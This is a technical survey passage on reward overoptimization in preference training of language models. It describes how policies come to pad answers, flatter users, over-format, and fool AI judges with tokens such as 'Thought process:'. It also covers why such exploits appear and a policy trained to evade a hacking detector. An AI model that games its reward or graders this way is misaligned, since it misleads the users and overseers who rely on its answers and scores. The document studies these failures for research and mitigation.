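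Shi and colleagues looked for signs of overoptimization that are easier to measure. They trained two sizes of Cohere's Command R model using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, with six settings for each. A separate reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The models did best when they gave the winning responses in the data a moderate probability. A quadratic curve relating win probability to the average log probability of those responses had about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but an improvement this large suggests that the relation is curved. Some DPO and IPO runs with very large margins between winning and losing responses got worse after 1,000 steps, about half an epoch.

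The two warning signs appeared under different losses. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy of the top ten tokens often started to fall at about the same time as the win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the total probability of those tokens fell. Developers can measure both signals without a judge, but they have to know which one to watch for a given loss. The best stopping point also depends on the purpose of the model. Checkpoints that gave the winning responses a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall, even when their win probability was lower.

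### Newer and larger models

Pythia models are small, old and very weak by today's standards, but the decline also occurs in a newer model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, ran the summarization experiment on Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs. With weak regularization, existing offline methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as the KL divergence grew.

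Rafailov and colleagues trained on human choices but evaluated with GPT-4, so differences between human and GPT-4 preferences could account for some of the decline. Nguyen and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using the same gold reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results, and performance still fell.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar result for open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. DPO improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, after which further tuning hurt. The developers therefore tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and settled on between 150,000 and 260,000 preference pairs.

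*GroupDPO* (2026), which covers versions of DPO that use a group of responses to each prompt, reports a much steeper fall. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained with one of these versions, scored 74.2% on MATH500, a set of math problems, at step 200. At step 1,139 it scored zero on MATH500 and five other math benchmarks, which suggests that it had stopped producing usable answers. With an extra loss term that keeps up the probability of the winning responses, the MATH500 score fell only from 87.4% at step 500 to 85.8% at the end.

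Win rate doesn't always peak early. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B with a variant of DPO that adjusts β separately for each preference pair. They report that the model's win rate and its distance from the reference policy both increased over the epoch.

### Reward hacking, overfitting or drift?

Rafailov and colleagues call the decline overoptimization but acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for DPO and related methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern with a separate, fixed reward model, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. DPO's proxy is instead the implicit reward. Its average over the policy's own samples is exactly β times the KL divergence from the reference, so it rises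 whenever the policy moves further from the reference, whatever the cause. For example, adding random noise to the model's weights would raise the implicit reward and make the answers worse, so the usual pattern can't distinguish reward hacking from other damage to the model.

To separate the possible explanations, it helps to define them more narrowly:

- Overfitting means learning accidents of the training pairs that don't carry over to new pairs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), which studies reward models, measures this by the loss over the whole population of pairs. It notes that the problem goes away with unlimited samples from a fixed distribution.
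- Reward hacking means learning a wrong preference, such as "longer is better", and following it to responses that the true reward would rank low.
- Drift means moving probability to responses about which the comparisons say nothing either way.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Observation | Overfitting | Reward hacking | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss when quality starts to fall | Rises | Can keep falling | Can keep falling |
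| Score from a separate reward model trained on the same pairs | Unclear | Keeps rising | Has no reason to rise |
| Effect of many more labels on the same responses | Removes the problem | Helps only if chance labels caused the error | Leaves the problem in place |

In the Pythia runs, quality fell within the first epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B on dialogue data. At first, the win rate rose along with the share of pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Later the win rate fell, although this share was still rising and the test loss was still falling. They measured win rates on prompts from the training set, so a failure to generalize to new prompts can't explain the fall either. Over five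 epochs the validation loss eventually rose, so ordinary overfitting also happens, but later.

Held-out loss can miss one kind of overfitting, though. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) uses the term "reward hacking" for the damage caused by chance labels on rarely sampled responses. Suppose a good response appears in most of the pairs and a bad one, with a reward lower by one, appears only once. If the two are compared, a Bradley-Terry rater has a 27% chance of choosing the bad response. If that happens, DPO will make the bad response more likely because of a single label.

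For any dataset size, there are three-response problems in which DPO and IPO have at least about a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This can happen when a chance label favors a rare bad response. Changing β doesn't prevent it, and it can happen with little divergence from the starting policy. Chance can also make a rare good response lose, and training can then worsen a policy that was already the best available. Because these responses are rare in the data, they have little effect on held-out loss. Whether to call this overfitting or overoptimization is partly a question of wording, since the model has overfitted to a chance label and so learned a falsely high reward for a bad response.

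For small margins, DPO's loss is roughly the sum of a term that pushes winners above losers and a term that penalizes the square of the margin. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the gradient of the squared term would match that of the KL penalty in RLHF if the pairs came from the current policy, but that with offline pairs the match breaks down as the policy drifts away from the reference. The squared term can even lower the probabilities of winners and losers together, leaving more for other responses. In their example with four responses, the gradients of the squared term and the true KL penalty pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but they diverged quickly as β shrank and sometimes pointed in opposing directions.

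They then weighted each pair by how much more likely its responses were under the current policy than under the reference policy. With this change, performance in the summarization experiment no longer declined. The drift explanation predicts this result, but the result isn't decisive. The weights tend to shrink as training goes on, so the method also works like early stopping, which would help under any of the three explanations.

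Drift is still the best single explanation for the early decline. It fits both the falling test loss and the collapse in *GroupDPO*, where keeping the winning responses' probability up prevented the worst of the damage. Reward hacking in the narrower sense, such as an extrapolated preference for length, can occur in the same runs. To distinguish it from drift, one could train a reward model on the same pairs and use it to score successive checkpoints. If the score kept rising while quality fell, the error would come from the comparisons themselves. If the score fell too, drift would be the more likely cause.

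Win rates show that offline training can make a model worse, but they don't identify the responses that replaced the good ones, because a judge may mark down a padded summary and an incoherent one equally. A similar win-rate curve in an online run could come from very different responses.

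## Exploits inherited from a fixed preference dataset

Padding is the best-documented exploit that offline training picks up from its data. Raters choose the longer answer slightly more often, so a policy that fits their choices learns to write longer answers without having to search for the exploit. A model can learn to agree with the user or format heavily in the same way. Even when raters are unbiased, an exploit can arise by chance if a poor response appears in very few comparisons and happens to win.

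### How three extra tokens become thirty

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. In both datasets the winners are only a little longer than the losers, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for the summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for the conversations. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. Their length increased as β decreased.

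A gap of three tokens looks far too small to do this, but the effect of β on the optimum can account for it. Suppose that raters care only about length, that each extra token adds a small amount c to the reward, and that lengths follow a normal distribution with variance s², both in the data and under the reference policy. With Bradley-Terry raters, winners are then longer than losers by about c·s² on average. The closed-form optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(c·length/β), which raises the average length by c·s²/β. Therefore

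increase in average length ≈ (average winner length − average loser length) / β.

For the summaries, the gap of 2.7 tokens becomes an increase of 27 tokens at β = 0.1 and 54 tokens at β = 0.05, from a starting length of around 37. The result is about the right size, although real lengths aren't normally distributed and a training run may stop well short of the optimum. The increase requires no search and no mislabelled pairs. The policy only has to extend a mild preference for length to summaries of 64 tokens or more, which the raters hardly ever saw.

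Park and colleagues also looked for the length bias in DPO's implicit reward. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's preferred and rejected answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the trained policy wrote. They conclude that DPO's implicit reward goes wrong outside the training distribution, much as a separate reward model does.

Part of that correlation, though, follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. It adds up a log ratio for each token, and on the policy's own samples the average of each log ratio is the KL divergence at that position, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore get more implicit reward even if the policy is not biased toward length, so the doubling in length is better evidence of the exploit than the regression is.

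Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on three sizes of Pythia. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more at every size when the KL budget was tight. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies more on simple features. This is compatible with a weak penalty producing the longest answers, because under a tight budget the policy changes less overall but length makes up a larger share of the change.

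The exploit also appears early. On the conversations, DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first 10% of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at the same point. Further training increased length and KL divergence but not the win rate. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher than without the penalty, with answers about half as long. The unpenalized model did worse even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long answers.

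Some of the extra length comes from DPO's optimization rather than from the labels. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that this optimization is sensitive to length. A corrected version of the loss cut output length by 10–40% and improved performance.

### Slight preferences for agreement and formatting

Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user when the user is wrong, is also commonly attributed to human feedback. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on the datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where the public votes between two chatbots' answers) and Community Alignment (with annotators in five countries). An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the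 other response did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the idea that they simply like flattery. But the datasets differed a lot on harder cases. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but disfavored it by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

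*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models, and found that annotators favored structured formatting more strongly than jargon. They chose the response with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it, compared with 54.4% for jargon.

Even mild preferences like these can change the policy a lot when β is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log odds that one beats the other. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of producing that response rather than the other by exp(gap/β). The table shows the result at β = 0.1 if the responses differ only in this feature.

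| Feature | Dataset | Wins for the response with more of it, leaving out ties | Implied reward gap | Multiplier on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Community Alignment | 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| Jargon | Skywork | 54.4% | 0.18 | 5.8 |
| Agreement | HH-RLHF | 58.8% | 0.35 | 35 |
| Agreement | Chatbot Arena | 58.9% | 0.36 | 37 |
| Structure | Skywork | 65.5% | 0.64 | 610 |

Multipliers this large are unlikely in practice. Responses that use lists or agree with the user also differ in other ways, and a model can learn to favor those differences instead. Training also stops before the optimum. But a modest preference in the labels can produce a strong one in the policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even if a dataset rewards agreement because the claims are valid, a model may learn a broader association between agreement and reward.

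Olmo 3 7B, a widely studied open model, fits that warning. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes a different view of where sycophancy comes from, and counts about 17 supervised examples for every preference pair in the same model's training. Supervised training could well have introduced the tendency, but the number of examples doesn't explain why the rate more than doubled during DPO.

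The rater is often an AI model, and AI raters have stronger biases than human raters. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. People and GPT-4 both favored longer answers, bold text and lists, but GPT-4 usually did so more strongly, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled after scoring specific qualities such as truthfulness, had weaker format biases than the datasets labelled by general preference. The difference between AI and human raters is larger for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues had an AI rewrite answers to be more sycophantic, and AI judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

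### When chance decides the label

Even fair raters sometimes choose the worse response, and a single such label can mislead DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian define two types of reward hacking that involve rarely compared responses. In Type I, training promotes a poor response that won by chance. In Type II, training demotes a good response that lost by chance.

A small example, adapted from their proofs, has three responses and 100 comparisons. Each comparison has a 99% chance of being between A and B and a 1% chance of being between A and C. The probability that C appears exactly once is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. Suppose A and B are both good, with a true reward of 1, and C is poor, with a true reward of 0. If C appears once, it has a 27% chance of beating A, so there is about a 10% chance that the data contain 99 comparisons between A and B and one that C wins.

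DPO has no other evidence about C, so it lowers the loss by raising C's probability as far as the policy class allows. In the proofs, each response has a score between 0 and 1, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, so no response can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. Without this cap, C's margin over A would keep growing. To isolate the effect of the single label, the proofs also give DPO the correct scores for A and B.

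The Type II example swaps the rewards, so A and B are poor and C is good. C again has about a 10% chance of appearing once and losing, in which case DPO lowers its score to zero. In both cases below, the starting policy is already the best available.

| | True rewards of A, B, C | Starting probabilities | After DPO | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 33%, 33%, 33% | falls from 0.84 to 0.67 |
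| Type II | 0, 0, 1 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 33%, 33%, 33% | falls from 0.58 to 0.33 |

Proposition 1 generalizes the Type I case to any number of comparisons greater than one. The 10% chance of failure mentioned earlier for DPO and IPO comes from this result, and its exact value is 1/(e(1+e)), or about 9.9%. The result holds even though more than half of the data concerns the best responses. It also applies to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, and to χPO, which uses a stronger penalty than KL, provided that χPO's β is at most one third.

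Proposition 2 shows that for three or more comparisons, there is a Type II problem in which the starting policy is already the best available and training lowers its performance by more than 0.1, again with probability at least 9.9%. Adding a loss term that keeps up the probability of the winners doesn't prevent this, because the good response lost its only comparison. Methods designed for sparse data can help, but the one that Rashidinejad and Tian prove safe in the Type I example still fails in the Type II example unless the labels can also change during training.

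The propositions hold at any dataset size because the rare comparison has probability 1/N, where N is the number of comparisons, so it becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its probability stayed at 1%, 10,000 comparisons would include C about 100 times, C would win about 27 of those in the Type I case, and DPO would learn the right order. More labels of the same kind therefore correct chance errors, but they only make a rater bias easier to learn.

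In real datasets most responses appear in only one comparison, so a model has to rely on features that many responses share. A few examples can be enough to teach it to prefer such a feature. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 71,600 pairs with no lists or bold text, plus a few pairs in which the formatted version always won. Adding about 100 of these pairs (0.14%) raised the model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5% and, in a separate run, raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

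A useless feature would almost never win 100 out of 100 comparisons by chance, but it would win five out of five about 3% of the time, and a large dataset has many rare features. The smallest dose in the experiment was 100 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether five would be enough to matter.

### The reward model starts with the same exploits

Switching to online training doesn't remove these problems if the reward model is trained on the same pairs. In the three-response example, a reward model fitted to the 100 comparisons would be wrong about C in the same way as DPO. In theory, RLHF and DPO also have the same optimum, so the length formula and the table of multipliers apply to both.

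Real reward models sometimes exaggerate patterns in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four existing reward models trained on the Skywork dataset, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, close to the rate at which people chose it. When the pairs differed in vagueness or jargon, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. Across the five features studied, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

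For sycophancy, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced the path from a reward model's preference to a policy's behavior. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with a user's false belief, and let the gap be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. When optimization is weak (a large β), the probability of agreement changes by about

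p · (1 − p) · gap / β.

Training barely changes a model that almost never accepts a particular falsehood (p near zero), and it most changes a model that wavers between accepting and rejecting it. With stronger optimization, average rewards no longer determine the direction of the change, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

To find out how common a positive gap is, researchers took a set of questions that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The gap was positive, meaning agreement had the higher average reward, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the theory and shows that optimization against a flawed reward model doesn't always make sycophancy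 worse.

### Which regime amplifies an inherited bias more?

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used one reward model with injected biases toward lists and bold text in offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, all starting from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. For the offline run, the starting model wrote all the responses and the reward model labelled them once. The iterative run split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, with new responses in each round. Both iterative DPO and PPO produced more formatted answers than offline DPO. One round of iterative DPO, with a third of the prompts, matched the offline run.

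They attribute this to the online methods continuing to explore and exploit the reward model. That is plausible, because the policy writes more lists after the first round, and the reward model can then choose among answers with even more lists. But the penalty for drifting from the reference policy was not equally strong in all three methods. The iterative run also replaced the reference policy after every round. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds by exp(gap/β) again, so three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.033. The PPO run started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the offline value. Some of the extra formatting could therefore come from the weaker penalty rather than from fresh samples.

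A fairer test would compare the methods at equal drift or with a fixed reference policy and the same β. The evidence so far suggests that online training amplifies an inherited bias more under common settings, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from sampling. Offline training doesn't protect against the bias either, as the doubled answer lengths and the change in Olmo 3 show.

### What a fixed set of pairs cannot pass on

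A preference label carries information only about how two responses differ. If both answers in every pair were equally long, the labels could not show a preference for length. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward gap between sycophantic agreement and correction can come only from pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them.

However, the differences between winning and losing responses that lead to an exploit need not be visible. Olmo 3's developers had GPT models judge the responses for some of its preference pairs and built the rest with "delta learning", which takes the winner from a stronger model and the loser from a weaker one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* trained a separate model on each portion. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase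 in sycophancy, while the delta-learning pairs alone produced a larger increase than the full dataset. Across two base models and training pipelines, the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that supplied the winners and losers predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

This transfer can happen even when the text of the pairs is neutral. The feature that varies may then be a subtle trace of which model wrote each response. An audit that looks only for agreement in the text, as in the Meta study, could miss that trace. Deleting every example of an unwanted pattern is a more drastic precaution, and it mostly worked for Zhang and colleagues. The reward model they trained without lists or bold text was neutral about lists. It still scored bold text higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, though that is only about two standard errors above an even split.

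Preference labels can't reward an exploit that has neither a visible feature nor a trace in the data. For example, no response in a dataset of Reddit summaries passes a programming test by detecting the test and returning the expected answer, so only drift could make that trick more likely. Records of agents at work, however, may already contain it.

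## How an exploit is found against a live reward model

Online training can reinforce an exploit that resembles nothing in the preference data, but only if the policy sometimes produces it and the reward model overrates it. Some obvious flaws in a reward model therefore go unexploited for a whole training run because the policy never produces the outputs that would trigger them.

### Sample, score, compare, update

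At each step of online training, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt. In PPO, the baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. GRPO uses the average score of the responses to that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the updated policy generates the next batch of responses.

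In the earlier three-response example, the proxy rewards are 0 for the ordinary response, 0.5 for the better one and 2 for the exploit. With eight responses per group, a typical early group has seven ordinary responses and one better one. The average reward is 0.06, so the better response has an advantage of 0.44 and gains probability, as the designers intended. If one of the ordinary responses happens to be the exploit instead, the average rises to 0.31. The exploit then has an advantage of 1.69 and the better response only 0.19, so the update pushes the exploit up nine times as hard as the better response.

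After that, as the exploit becomes more likely, more copies of it appear in later batches. Once it fills half of a group and the better response fills the other half, the average score is 1.25 and the better response has an advantage of −0.75, so training makes it less likely even though its score hasn't changed. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty doesn't stop this until the exploit's share reaches about 97%, the optimum calculated earlier. Until then, the exploit's score minus its penalty stays above that of the other responses.

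### The chance of ever sampling it

The exploit starts with a probability of one in a million. In N independent samples, a response with probability p appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance of sampling the exploit at least once is about 9.5% with 100,000 samples, 50% with about 693,000, and 95% with about three million. Most runs with 100,000 samples therefore never sample the exploit and learn only from the other two responses. If such a run reaches the optimum for those two, it gives the better one about 94% of the probability and has a mean true reward of 0.47. The ideal optimum for the same reward model and β has a mean true reward of −0.95.

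A single lucky sample usually isn't enough either. If one update doubled the exploit's probability to two in a million, the next copy would still be about 500,000 samples away. A rough model shows how this affects timing. Suppose that each rewarded copy raises the exploit's log probability by a small amount c, and that each step draws N samples. The expected number of copies per step is Np, so p grows by a fraction cNp per step. This means that 1/p falls by about cN at every step, and the exploit takes off after roughly

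1 / (c · N · starting probability) steps.

An exploit that starts out a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times longer to start growing quickly. In the formula for the ideal optimum, the same rarity hardly matters, because at β = 0.1 an extra 0.69 of proxy reward fully offsets it. So results about optimal policies can be a poor guide to what a finite run will do.

### Exploits that policies found in AI judges

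Several teams have watched policies find exploits in AI judges, mostly on math problems where a language model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language model regraded the answers the checker rejected. The team then fine-tuned this language model, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the grades GPT-4o gave the same policy, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy was answering with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish.

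The problem also occurred with a much larger judge, of 72 billion parameters, in a run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, as it wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". On one set of questions, the judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that this phrase came to make up 94% of the policy's outputs.

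This exploit was probably easy to reach, because ordinary solutions often begin with the same words. The policy only had to end its answer too early, which may take one unlikely token. Chance still matters. *Checking the Checkers* also reports 10 runs against a pass-or-fail judge that differed only in their random seeds. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps.

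### Predicting which exploit takes off

Huang and colleagues found that their judge also accepted many nonsense answers before fine-tuning when they tested it directly, but no policy exploited that original version during training. They suspected that their policies weren't strong enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a simpler explanation based on how often the policy gets rewarded for each exploit. It defines a pattern's exposure as the probability that the starting policy produces the pattern times the probability that the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded copies per step.

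Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known patterns, including lone symbols, reasoning openers and bare claims that the answer is correct. Their starting policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced any of these patterns in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, one appears about every 36 training steps, and no exploit took hold in three control runs of 300 steps. To study exploits that do take hold, they fine-tuned the policy on data in which each pattern replaced between 0.3% and 4% of the examples, then trained it against seven judges.

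An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one that the policy produced most often came first in only 2. Each pattern that took hold had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it did. The number of steps needed was almost inversely proportional to exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales, where the rough model above predicts −1.

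A one-in-a-million exploit is far out of reach for a run of this size. With 256 responses per step and a judge that always accepts the exploit, collecting even 234 rewards at the initial rate would take about 900,000 steps.

Exposure also explains most of the difference between the two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. From the same starting policies, training against the fine-tuned judge ended in exploitation for all three random seeds, while training against the original did so for one of the three. The main weakness of this evidence is the deliberate seeding, which made the patterns far more likely at the start than they naturally were. A larger model could also find exploits outside the 14.

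The baseline also affects the outcome. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, so a reward counts for more when the other responses fail. On hard problems, where the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers early in training, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, even though some patterns had more exposure on easy problems than had been enough for exploitation on hard ones.

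As the baseline rises, one exploit can also replace another. In two runs, "{" spread first because the policy produced it more often, although the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often (86% against 69%). Once most responses in each group used "{", the average score was close to 69%, so only a response that the judge accepted more often than that could still become more common. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" in both runs. How often the policy produces an exploit at the start therefore predicts which one spreads first, but not necessarily which one it ends up using.

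### What brings a rare exploit within reach

The long wait applies to an exploit that doesn't raise the reward until it is complete. Many exploits raise it in stages. Suppose the reward model gives some extra credit for each choice in the version that requires six one-in-ten choices. The first choice appears in about 26 of 256 responses, so training can reinforce it immediately. Once three of the choices have each reached a probability of 90%, with the other three still at 10%, the complete exploit appears in about one in 1,400 samples.

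In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) followed an exploit of this kind from the start. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features of a request determined each decision. Their proxy reward checked whether the features cited in the explanation were enough to determine the decision, but it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Citing another feature could therefore raise the reward but never lower it, and the policy could easily add one.

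The number of citations began to climb within the first third of a 150-step run. By the end, the two trained models cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features, and in one typical explanation only three of the eight cited features mattered. The proxy reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact reward, the same training raised the true reward to 0.87. The proxy did some damage in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, though the amount varied.

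An even cruder reward caused less trouble. Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the words "allow" or "block", regardless of how good the explanation was. Nearly every response got full marks, so the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps and the policy had almost nothing to learn from. An error in the reward can steer training only if it causes responses in the same group to get different scores.

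An exploit is also found sooner if it works on many prompts. Suppose a run draws 100,000 samples, with ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts. An exploit that works on only one prompt has ten chances to appear, so its probability of appearing is about one in 100,000 at the rate used above. An exploit that works on every prompt, such as "{", has 100,000 chances, and an update on one prompt makes it more likely on the others.

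The effect can carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to look for exploits in a reward model for programming tasks while evading a detector. The policy's sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although its training did not reward it.

Sampling temperature changes the starting odds. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so temperatures above 1 make rare choices more likely. The table applies this rescaling to the three whole responses.

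| Temperature | Exploit's probability | Chance of at least one in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 in a million | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1.2 | 9 in a million | 61% |
| 1.5 | 87 in a million | 99.98% |

Real models apply the temperature token by token, so the effect depends on how the exploit divides into tokens. If the exploit requires choosing a 10% token over a 90% token six times, a temperature of 1.2 makes the whole sequence about seven times as likely, compared with nine times in the table. A higher temperature also makes other odd responses more common, and the reward model may score those inaccurately too.

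### What an exploration bonus does with a proxy reward

Good responses can be as hard to find as exploits, and some algorithms deliberately search for them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that ordinary online DPO can miss the best response for a very long time. For small β, they construct a problem with two responses, where the better one starts out so unlikely that the policy may never try it. Online DPO then has a constant chance of staying well below the optimum for at least ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about six rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

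Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response in each round from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then has a person or a model label the pair. It adds a term to the DPO loss:

α · (sum of log π(y) over the responses drawn from the reference policy).

Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already produces, which raises the probability of others. This follows the principle of optimism under uncertainty, which treats untried responses as if they might be very good. If one of them is, the policy has found something valuable, and if not, training on its label corrects the mistake.

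In the three-response example, suppose that the labels come from a flawed reward model and that the data so far compare only the ordinary response with the better one. These comparisons don't determine the exploit's probability. The XPO term keeps falling as that probability rises, so the next policy makes the exploit as likely as the policy class allows. The exploit is then almost certain to appear in the next round.

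If the labels follow the true reward, the exploit wins only 27% of comparisons with the ordinary response. The policy learns to avoid it after a few rounds, so exploration has exposed a bad response that offline training could have drifted into. If the labels follow the proxy, the exploit wins 88% of the time and the policy keeps it. The reward model also overrates the exploit, so its labels appear to confirm the optimistic guess.

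Xie and colleagues prove that XPO efficiently finds a policy that is nearly optimal under whatever reward produces the labels. The guarantee therefore applies equally to rare good answers and rare exploits. With a real language model, XPO's bonus would spread probability over a huge number of untried responses rather than a single one, so XPO would find any particular exploit more slowly.

Their experiment shows no sign of such a failure. They ran three rounds of XPO on Llama-3-8B, with a learned preference model as the labeler. The trained model scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 24.9 for iterative DPO without the bonus. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, it scored 76.0% compared with 72.9%. They warn that chat win rates can differ by three or four points between random seeds, so the Arena-Hard gain could be noise. Three rounds are also a weak test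 for rare exploits.

### The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples

While the policy is finding the reward model's existing errors, the reward model's average accuracy in practice also falls. Its weights don't change during the run, but it becomes less accurate because the policy's responses look less and less like the ones in the reward model's training data.

Tang and colleagues measured this on four preference datasets. They trained a 770-million-parameter proxy on labels from an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The proxy then labelled pairs of new responses from the policy during 4,000 steps of online training, and its labels matched the gold model's less often as training went on. It still ranked the pairs more accurately than the trained policies did when used as classifiers. Tang and colleagues think the decline partly explains why online training overoptimizes. Some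 of the decline could have a more harmless cause, since two responses from a well-trained policy may be close in quality and hard for any model to rank.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tie the errors more closely to unfamiliar text. They trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own preference data as well as to score responses. They call a new response unsupported if it contains a token to which this predictor assigns almost no probability. They then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model three times and paired each sampled response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The pairing makes the comparison less sensitive to similarity among late samples.

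| PPO run | Proxy accuracy on supported responses | On unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The proxy did about as well on supported responses as on its test set, but little better than chance on unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training. Length may explain part of the gap, because a single odd token makes a response unsupported and longer responses are more likely to contain one.

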